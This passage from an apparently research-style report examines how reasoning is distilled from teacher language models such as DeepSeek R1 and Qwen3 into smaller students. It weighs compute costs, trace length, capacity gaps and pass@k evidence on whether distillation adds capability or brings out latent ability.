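Alibaba's Qwen team did this with its smaller Qwen3 models (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). The team first trained the students on text from larger models. The students then wrote their own answers, and the team trained them to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. The team also compared this second step with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B model and using only maths and code questions.

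| Qwen3-8B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher text | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the chip time, 1,800 hours. Yang and colleagues don't say how those hours were split between teacher and student, and the total excludes the teacher's own training, which included reinforcement learning. As in the smaller experiment by Thinking Machines, the student didn't have to repeat a search that another model had already done.

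Thinking Machines repeated the approach and did separate the two. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 questions answered by QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, then compared two ways of raising its AIME score from 60% to 70%. The last two rows of the table show the compute for that second stage.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP | Teacher's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 samples of teacher text | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 69% |
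| Then more text, up to 2 million samples | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 69% |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 51% |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much compute as training on more of the teacher's text if that text is already available, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate it. Both figures are rough, because nobody ran the training on 2 million samples, and the 70% score for it assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate.

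The estimate of the teacher's share of the compute in on-policy distillation is also rough. Thinking Machines calculated it for a teacher with 32 billion parameters but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better and would need about a quarter of the compute. The Qwen team had distilled Qwen3-8B from larger models, so the student's capability had passed through at least two teachers. A count that includes only the immediate teacher would leave out those larger models.

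By these figures, training the student on text and then with on-policy distillation took 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and running the teachers took another 9.3 × 10²⁰. If the 8B base model saw all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's pretraining data, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's training then used 0.03% as much compute as pretraining, or 0.08% counting the teachers.

The teacher adds less to training time than its FLOP count suggests. The student has to generate its answer one token at a time, while the teacher can grade the finished answer in a single pass and doesn't need updating. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one 4B teacher with three fixed models, one of 8B and two of 4B, lengthened each training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

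*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have since adopted on-policy distillation as well. The method does not work with every pair of models. The paper's experiments suggest that the student and teacher have to reason in compatible ways and that the teacher has to offer something the student hasn't met in training, so a higher test score alone doesn't make a model a useful teacher.

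### Where long traces repay their compute

Most distillation of reasoning still relies on long written traces. Boizard and colleagues compared training on traces with training on ordinary answers, and examined which tasks and student sizes justify the extra compute. Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 1.3 million general questions twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without. The team trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks, grouped by subject and by whether they were multiple-choice. Since the teacher and the questions were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the traces.

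The table shows how many points higher each student scored after training on traces than after training on ordinary answers.

| Type of test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Maths, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

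Traces nearly always help a student of a given size. A developer can save compute by training a larger student on ordinary answers instead, but how much depends on the task. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on ordinary answers was about as accurate as a 3B student trained on traces, which took five times as much compute to train. On open-ended maths, a 7B student trained on ordinary answers matched a 1.5B student trained on traces, which took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

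Traces were most competitive on open-ended tasks, with students of 7 billion parameters or more. Boizard and colleagues added pairs of open-ended and multiple-choice tests in law, code and physics, and found that test format mattered more than subject. They are less clear about how traces and ordinary answers compare at equal training compute for students of 7B and above. In one passage they report that no student trained on traces matched one trained on ordinary answers with the same compute, and in another that traces took the lead on open-ended tasks from 7B upwards. The safer reading is that the two come close at that size. A developer can get most of the benefit of traces with less compute by training on ordinary answers first and using traces for only the last quarter of the samples.

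All these comparisons leave out the teacher's compute, and including it would make traces look worse. If traces are ten times as long as ordinary answers, then by the 6N formula, training a 3B student on the traces takes about four times the compute of training a 7B student on the answers. If a teacher that uses 22 billion parameters per token writes both the traces and the answers, including its compute raises the ratio to about seven.

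### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A teacher can also be too advanced for its student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems and averaged their scores over five maths tests. They compared training on long traces from a reasoning model with training on short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared training on solutions from ordinary models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters.

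| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and the two smallest also did better with the weaker teacher. Llama students showed a similar pattern. The gap was smaller for students already specialised in maths, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the subject knowledge needed to follow a strong reasoner. That fits the good results of DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from a maths model. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3B student's average to 45.9, higher than with either kind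 of data alone.

The boundary at 3 billion parameters is probably not fixed. Boizard and colleagues found that traces raised the open-ended maths scores of 1.5B and 3B students by 15 to 20 points, but they trained base models on 1.3 million examples, while Li and colleagues used 7,500 examples and models that had already learned to follow instructions.

When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tested the students before distillation, and Li and colleagues had not reported those scores. In most cases distillation had made the students worse. The original comparison therefore mostly showed how much each teacher harmed models that were already good at maths.

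It also put strong teachers at a disadvantage by keeping only the problems that both teachers had solved. Kajitsuka and colleagues ran a new comparison in which each teacher could use all its correct answers. They chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and looked for a pattern in which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students. When they compared large and small teachers, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and the pattern appeared on eight of those. When they compared long and short traces, the pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. Where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so the counts are approximate.

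A follow-up test showed that most of the stronger teachers' advantage came from having more correct examples, and less from better reasoning in each example. We would expect this if teachers mainly contribute search, because a stronger teacher solves more problems and the filter keeps more of its outputs.

Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it also appears when the student matches token probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a student of fixed size, better teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse. As the teacher improved, its probabilities became harder for the student to reproduce. They attribute this to a difference in how much each model can learn, which depends only partly on size. Model family also matters. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that Qwen students learned more than Llama students from traces by the Qwen team's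 QwQ. The strongest available teacher therefore may not produce the strongest student, particularly when the student is small.

### Methods pass on more easily than facts

Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that a student can copy its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Reasoning distillation has since answered part of that criticism. The R1 students solve many more competition problems than their starting models did, and copying a confident style would not produce that improvement. The criticism about factual accuracy still largely holds.

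This can be checked on one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the test results in *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek's distilled 8B student both started from that base model. The last column shows how much of the gap between Meta's version and R1 the distilled student closed.

| Test | Meta's version | Distilled from R1 | R1 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
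| MATH-500 | 54.8 | 89.1 | 97.3 | 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.3 | 50.4 | 79.8 | 60% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8 | 49.0 | 71.5 | 42% |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 0.4 | 13.2 | 73.5 | 18% |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions in many subjects) | 61.7 | 66.4 | 92.9 | 15% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 34.0 | 34.5 | 82.7 | 1% |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 52.0 | 50.4 | 91.8 | none |

The student closed most of the gap with R1 in maths but almost none of it in regional knowledge. Its progress on GPQA Diamond, which requires both reasoning and scientific knowledge, was in between. Even the improvement in maths did not carry over fully to other languages. The student's AIME score fell from 50.4% to 13.2% on the translated problems, while R1's fell only from 79.8% to 73.5%.

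The training data partly explains this. The same few methods, such as checking a result or trying a simpler case, recur across hundreds of thousands of maths traces, and they work on new problems. A fact about Peruvian law helps only with questions about that fact, and the student can learn it only if it appears in the data. Over 90% of DeepSeek's tokens were maths and code, and the dataset was about a four-thousandth the size of Qwen2.5's reported pretraining data. The table therefore shows that R1's knowledge did not transfer along with its reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that a student could learn facts from text written to teach them.

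Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture with 30% chat data instead gave 36% on the documents and 79% on instructions. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction score to 83%. The teacher had not been trained on the documents, yet the student's score on them rose to 41%. The student recovered instruction-following behaviour from the teacher while keeping the facts it had learned from the documents.

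By the same logic, a student would probably learn dangerous knowledge mainly from teacher outputs that contain it, but this is an inference from harmless subjects and has not been tested.

### Narrow gains

The R1 students' high scores are mostly in maths, code and science. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the students with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models on 678 practical questions, covering tasks such as summarising text, extracting information and planning. A larger Qwen model scored the answers. On average, distillation improved the Qwen models' scores by 1.63% and the Llama models' by 2.65%, in relative terms. On logical reasoning alone, the gains were 9.50% for Qwen and 19.92% for Llama.

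Several students got worse at other tasks. The 8B Llama and 14B Qwen students got worse at understanding text, extracting information and writing. The 32B Qwen student got worse at understanding text, and the 70B Llama student at planning. Distillation helped most on hard questions and could lower scores on easy ones.

The two students built from Qwen's maths models are exceptions, with overall gains of 212% and 68%. The Qwen average must exclude them, because it would otherwise be far higher. Their starting models did so badly outside maths that almost any general training would have helped. The questions were mostly in Chinese, which probably favours Qwen. The test set is also small for comparing models over 27 kinds of task. An average gain of one or two per cent could easily be noise, but the contrast between reasoning and everything else is much larger.

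The Llama table above includes two more such cases. Meta's version scored 75.0% on a test of following precise instructions and 49.6% on a test of using software tools, while the distilled student scored 59.0% and 21.5%. Meta had trained its version for such uses, whereas DeepSeek's student started from the base model and learned only what was in the 800,000 samples.

Training a small student on maths traces can also leave it worse at general tasks than training it on ordinary maths answers. Boizard and colleagues trained one set of students on 300,000 maths questions only. On general open-ended tasks, the 0.5B student scored 23.6 points lower after training on traces than after training on ordinary answers to the same questions, so the subject alone can't explain the loss. For the 14B student, the difference was only 1.6 points.

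R1 itself is uneven in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues found that, compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, R1 was 5.4% better at logical reasoning and 3.0% better at planning, but 2.1% worse at understanding text and 1.6% worse at writing it. The students probably did not inherit these weaknesses directly from R1, because many of their training samples for writing and similar tasks came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

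## Whether distillation adds capability or brings out what the base already had

DeepSeek's students improved a great deal in maths and code and hardly at all in factual knowledge. R1's traces may have taught them methods they lacked, in which case distillation transferred a capability that DeepSeek had developed in R1. Or the base models may have learned both the maths and the methods in pretraining, and the traces only got them to use what they already knew.

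The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a base model. If distillation adds capability, the ratio test gave the wrong ceiling for the base model, because the ceiling depends on which teachers exist and rises when a better one appears. No testing before release can measure it. If the teacher's traces only bring out latent ability, the teacher's compute added little and the developer underestimated the ceiling from the start. Better testing might have found that ability, and keeping strong teachers away from outsiders would give little protection, because outsiders could bring it out in some other way.

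### Counting attempts to find the ceiling

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has some ability to solve it, though its average score barely shows this. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, as a rough measure of the ceiling. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, the score approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all.

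Suppose two models attempt ten problems. Model A solves each of them 10% of the time. Model B solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

Model B does more than four times as well as Model A on one attempt, but their curves cross at seven attempts. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the fine-tuning made the model reliable on half the problems and unable to solve the other half. If it had added ability without removing any, B's curve would have stayed above A's at any number of attempts.

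### Reinforcement learning and distillation over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew these curves for base models and for versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others from Omni-MATH and on MATH-500.

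| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on Omni-MATH almost tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of that fall came after step 150, at which point the model was still within a point of the base and slightly ahead of it on MATH-500. The loss was larger on Minerva Math, where a 32B base model led the version trained with reinforcement learning by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

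By contrast, the curve for DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed well above that of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. They concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, but they reported no scores for this comparison, and it covers only one student.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report that the smaller 1.5B student scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), while its starting model scored 56.7%. The starting model solved no more problems when given 512 attempts. The difference in coverage is real but small in absolute terms, since AIME has only 30 problems and the student solved 21 of them to the starting model's 17.

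In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues reported the same pattern in their own models. Averaged over three maths tests, reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. In the models that got both, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, reinforcement learning then turned the wider coverage from distillation into accuracy. Their explanation is that distillation leads the student to spread its probability over many kinds of solution, some of which it gets wrong, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on the solutions that already succeed.

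Pass@k can also rise without a teacher. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes a model without one, training it to take account of its earlier solutions when it writes another. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, pass@100 rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. Pass@100 also rose by about 12 points on two other coding tests. The model had only become more varied, and greater variety could also explain some of the rise that Javaheri and colleagues saw.

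### Is new knowledge what raises the ceiling?

Kim and colleagues suspected that distillation adds capability only when the traces contain knowledge the student lacks. To test this, they trained another student from the same 1.5B model on data meant to contain no new knowledge. They had the 1.5B model attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset 256 times and dropped those it never solved. QwQ wrote solutions to the rest, and the student trained on up to four correct ones per problem.

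This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the starting model's pass@k overtook the student's as k grew. Of the 18 hard problems that the starting model had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts, this student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

The experiment doesn't isolate knowledge as well as Kim and colleagues suggest. By their figures, the 1.5B model solved 97.2% of the training problems at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500. The two students differed far more in their training data. DeepSeek's trained on 800,000 samples credited to R1, and the other trained on at most about 29,000 from QwQ. A solution may also use a technique the model has never used, even if the model can already solve the problem. The result does show that a modest amount of distillation on familiar problems can raise accuracy without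 adding capability.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 74.8%, while its pass@256 stayed at about 97%. They then trained a fresh copy of the base on the reinforcement-learned model's correct answers, and the copy reached 74.2%. A copy trained on the base's own correct answers reached only 63.4%. The teacher's answers were much better training data, even though it could solve no more of the problems than the base could, given enough attempts. A large gain in accuracy after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student gained new capability from the teacher.

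### How few traces are enough

The best-known argument for elicitation is that a student needs very little data. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They then fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base for five passes on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the whole run used 46 million tokens, a compute ratio of about 0.0003%.

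| Contest | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 8 | Distilled, k = 1 | Distilled, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The student did better on one attempt than the base did on eight, and it beat three models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. The base probably knew most of the maths already and learned from R1 to keep trying, since 920 solutions seem too few to teach that much new maths. The student picked up R1's habit of writing words like "wait" and "alternatively", which the base hardly ever used. When Hu and colleagues blocked those words, accuracy fell somewhat, but the student still rechecked its work and changed approach. But eight attempts are too few to find the base's ceiling, so the table doesn't show whether the base would ever catch up, for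 example at k = 1,000.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, trained models on as few as 20 traces. Their experiment is more informative because they also varied who wrote the data. They collected solutions to 50 competition problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model, and from people who had competed in maths. They trained the Qwen2.5-32B base on each set and tested it on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT contests. The last column gives the score for the model's most common answer in 64 attempts.

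| Data for Qwen2.5-32B | Samples | One attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 QwQ traces in the prompt) | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| QwQ | 20 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| QwQ | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| QwQ, wrong answers only | 50 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary Qwen model | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| People, edited by a model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |

Twenty traces come to about 70,000 tokens, and traces with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, so the student can't have learned much mathematical fact from them. Yet if the base only needed a cue to reason carefully, the human solutions should have worked too. The volunteers wrote out their thinking at length, and over three further versions they added false starts, simple cases and steps in the order of discovery, but none of it helped. The QwQ traces that had worked on the 32B model also didn't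 help 7B and 14B models, so a base has to be strong enough to already have whatever the traces bring out.

### Structure against content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the training data in different ways to find out which parts of a trace matter. They started from 4,618 correct maths traces by QwQ, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version, and averaged its scores over four maths tests. For one run, they instead used 4,618 traces that ended in a wrong answer.

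| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |

A student trained on nonsensical arithmetic kept more than half of the gain, but lost all of it when the steps were shuffled. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the structure of a long trace, meaning how ideas are proposed, checked and abandoned, and that the content of each step matters little. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) similarly argues that traces mainly show a model how to organise knowledge it already has.

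"Matters little" is a bit strong. Wrong answers removed a third of the gain (3.2 of 9.6 points), and replacing every digit made the model useless. The averages are also noisy, because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. Even so, the difference between damaging the content and damaging the structure is too large to dismiss.

### What small datasets can't settle

All this shows that a student needs little text, but that text may still have contained something new, because a strong teacher wrote it. A habit can be missing from the base model even if it takes few words to describe. For example, a model that never checked an answer by substituting it back into the equation would gain a lot from learning to do so, though the habit can be explained in a dozen words.

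The teacher's influence is also present in a dataset of wrong answers. QwQ's failed solutions still show its way of trying an approach, testing it and turning back, which it learned from the Qwen team's training. The experiments by Li and colleagues separate methods from facts, but no dataset from a strong teacher, whatever its size, can show whether the methods were new to the student.

Du and colleagues did vary who wrote the examples, and the human-written ones failed, which suggests that the teacher contributed something. But the volunteers wrote in many styles, and Du and colleagues suspect that 50 inconsistent examples are hard to learn from. QwQ also comes from the same model family as the student, so its text may have worked better simply because it was closer to what the student would have written.

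*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that accuracy and loss can improve in the same way whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. It proposes measuring how much information the model takes from the data into its weights, which might tell the two apart. This quantity is the sum of the model's losses on each example before it has trained on that example, minus the finished model's total loss on the same examples. The paper uses toy models to work out which results would indicate eliciting and which teaching, so the measure still needs testing on distillation of this kind.

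### How far to trust pass@k

Pass@k can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 128 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The base model in the earlier example, which solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. A researcher who stopped there would probably place the problem above the ceiling, but would almost certainly place it below after 3,000 attempts. With unlimited attempts, every problem falls below the ceiling, because a language model assigns some probability to any text. The line between latent and new ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts a researcher makes.

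A model can also appear to gain the ability to solve new problems by chance. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran Qwen3-8B twice on the AIME problems of 2025 and 2026, with 128 attempts per problem and no training in between. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first run, then solved seven of them in the second. Over 110 such comparisons, the rate of false discoveries averaged 17.6%. The four-problem difference that Kim and colleagues found isn't far above this kind of noise, although their base model solved no additional problems with twice the attempts, which is some evidence that the difference is real.

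Some correct answers are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems as too easy to guess and read the reasoning on the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for four of six. They also found the same crossing curves for reinforcement learning on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. They did not read the distilled student's solutions, and its reasoning may need checking most. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits a distilled medical model's reasoning step by step. On questions both it and its base model answered correctly,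 37.5% of the distilled model's steps were wrong, compared with 22.1% of the base model's, excluding steps too uncertain to judge.

The choice of test and base model adds a further bias, because nearly all this evidence comes from competition maths and from Qwen models, which may have trained on the same or similar problems. Xu and colleagues describe MATH-500 as thoroughly contaminated. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the base's score at k = 8 fell from 46.9% on AIME 2024 to 27.9% on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out. The later exam may have been harder, but if the base had seen some of the 2024 problems in training, its score on that exam overstates what it could do by itself. Pretraining data may also include other models' reasoning traces, posted online, so an ability that looks latent in the base could have come from an earlier teacher.

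A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but few practical tasks have such a check. When there is no check, a teacher that raises a student's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two has added something valuable, even if the student already had the ability as measured by pass@k.

### The experiment that would decide it

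A better experiment would start with one base model and a set of training problems. A very strong model, a middling model, the base and human experts would each solve the problems, and the researchers would keep the same number of correct solutions, of similar length, from each. They would fine-tune a separate copy of the base on each set of solutions, then give every copy hundreds of attempts at problems written after the base's pretraining ended. They would need several training runs per set, repeated tests of a copy that hadn't been fine-tuned to measure the noise, and at least one base from outside the Qwen family.

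If distillation only brings out what the base already had, the copies should score about the same at high k, including the one trained on the base's own solutions. If it adds capability, those scores should rise with the strength of the teacher, and the gains should include problems that the base never solves.

The researchers would also have to decide which training problems to use. Keeping only the problems that every trace author solved makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out those only the strong teacher can solve, where new capability is most likely to show. They should therefore run the comparison both with and without that restriction. *PACT* (2026) includes a restricted comparison for models that use software tools. An 8B and a 235B teacher supplied equal numbers of valid traces for the same 1,096 prompts. The larger teacher's student scored only 1.3 to 1.5 points higher with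 plain fine-tuning, and 3 to 4 points higher with *PACT*'s own training method. This suggests that the stronger teacher adds little on tasks both teachers can do, but the experiment didn't measure what it adds on other tasks.

Some recent work favours the base's own data. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) compares training a student on its own solutions with training it on those of a 235B teacher, scored at k = 64 on the hardest problems from two coding benchmarks. With ordinary sampling, the student scored 5.8% after training on its own solutions and 13.4% after training on the teacher's. With two methods that produce more varied solutions, it scored 20.1% and 22.8% after training on its own and about 18% after training on the teacher's. The teacher's advantage therefore disappeared when the student's own data was more varied. However, students trained on the teacher's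 data often reached the length limit before finishing an answer, which put that data at a disadvantage.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on R1's responses lowered its scores on some hard benchmarks, while training it on 6,000 examples of the model correcting its own mistakes raised its average accuracy by 7.8%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained extensively after pretraining, so it may have had less to learn from R1 than a base model would.

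Xu and colleagues came closest to running the full experiment, and their results suggest instead that distillation adds capability. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each on about 250 solutions. In some runs the model wrote the solutions itself, and the researchers kept those that matched either the known answer or the model's own majority vote. In others the solutions came from a teacher, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. To reduce noise, they compared each trained model with 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained one. On AIME 2025 and 2026, the teacher's data raised accuracy from 18% to between 31% and 34%, while self-training changed it by at most about three points.

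They then looked at the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The teacher's data clearly improved the success rate on 8 to 11 of them in each run, and self-training did so on none to two. The teacher's larger overall gain did not explain the difference. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the count was five with the teacher's data and two with self-training, which could be chance. The teacher's data made rare successes much more common, but the experiment was too small to show whether it also let the model solve problems that it could not solve at all before.

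Even this result is hard to interpret, because the student, Qwen3-8B, is itself a distilled model. The Qwen team's own 8B student reached 65.5% on AIME 2025, so a starting score of 18% suggests that Xu and colleagues tested the model with its long reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, their teacher may have partly restored an ability the model had learned from earlier teachers. Ruling that out would require repeating the experiment on a true base model, with teachers of several strengths and enough new problems that the base never solves.

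## Four ways to count the teacher's compute

DeepSeek had to build R1 before its traces could train any students, whether those traces added capability or only brought out what the base models already had. The compute ratio of 0.05% to 0.07% for Qwen2.5-32B leaves out the compute used to build R1. It is hard to decide how much of that compute to add, because one teacher can train many students, and both the teacher and the base model may have had teachers of their own. Depending on the counting rule, the ratio for this student ranges from 0.05% to over 100%.

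### The formulas

Let B be the compute that went into pretraining the base model, S the student-side compute, G the generation compute and T the teacher training compute. They combine into four counts:

- student-only count: S / B
- generation count: (S + G) / B
- full count: (S + G + T) / B
- shared count: (S + G + T/m) / B, where m is the number of uses that split the teacher's training between them

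The student-only count is the compute ratio in its usual form. When the student trains on text, parameters and tokens are enough for a rough estimate of each quantity:

- S ≈ 6 × the student's parameters × the tokens it trains on
- G ≈ 2 × the teacher's parameters × the tokens it writes, including those in rejected answers
- T ≈ 6 × the teacher's parameters × its pretraining tokens, plus the compute for its later training

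For R1, the parameter count in these formulas is the 37 billion that work on each token, not the full 671 billion.

### What R1 took to build

DeepSeek pretrained R1's base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

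DeepSeek reports chip-hours but not FLOP for the other stages. The table converts these hours to FLOP at the same average speed and compares the result with the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B.

| Stage | H800 hours | FLOP | Share of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 95% |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 4.2% |
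| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 5.1 × 10²² | 1.5% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,930,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 105% |

R1-Zero's training counts toward the teacher's cost because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers, rewritten by V3 and checked by people, to start R1's training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the three stages specific to R1 cost $294,000, including $10,000 to create the data. By the earlier estimate, training the 32B student cost $2,300 to $3,400, less than creating the data.

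The figures for the last three stages are rough. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak throughout, creating the data would have taken about 0.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining compute, and the three stages together about 15%. The true figures are probably far lower, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. With the assumptions used earlier for Qwen2.5-32B's reinforcement learning (6,000 tokens per answer and 10N operations per token), R1-Zero's 10,400 steps come to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the table. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model, which looks too high, since the share was less than 4% even by chip-hours.

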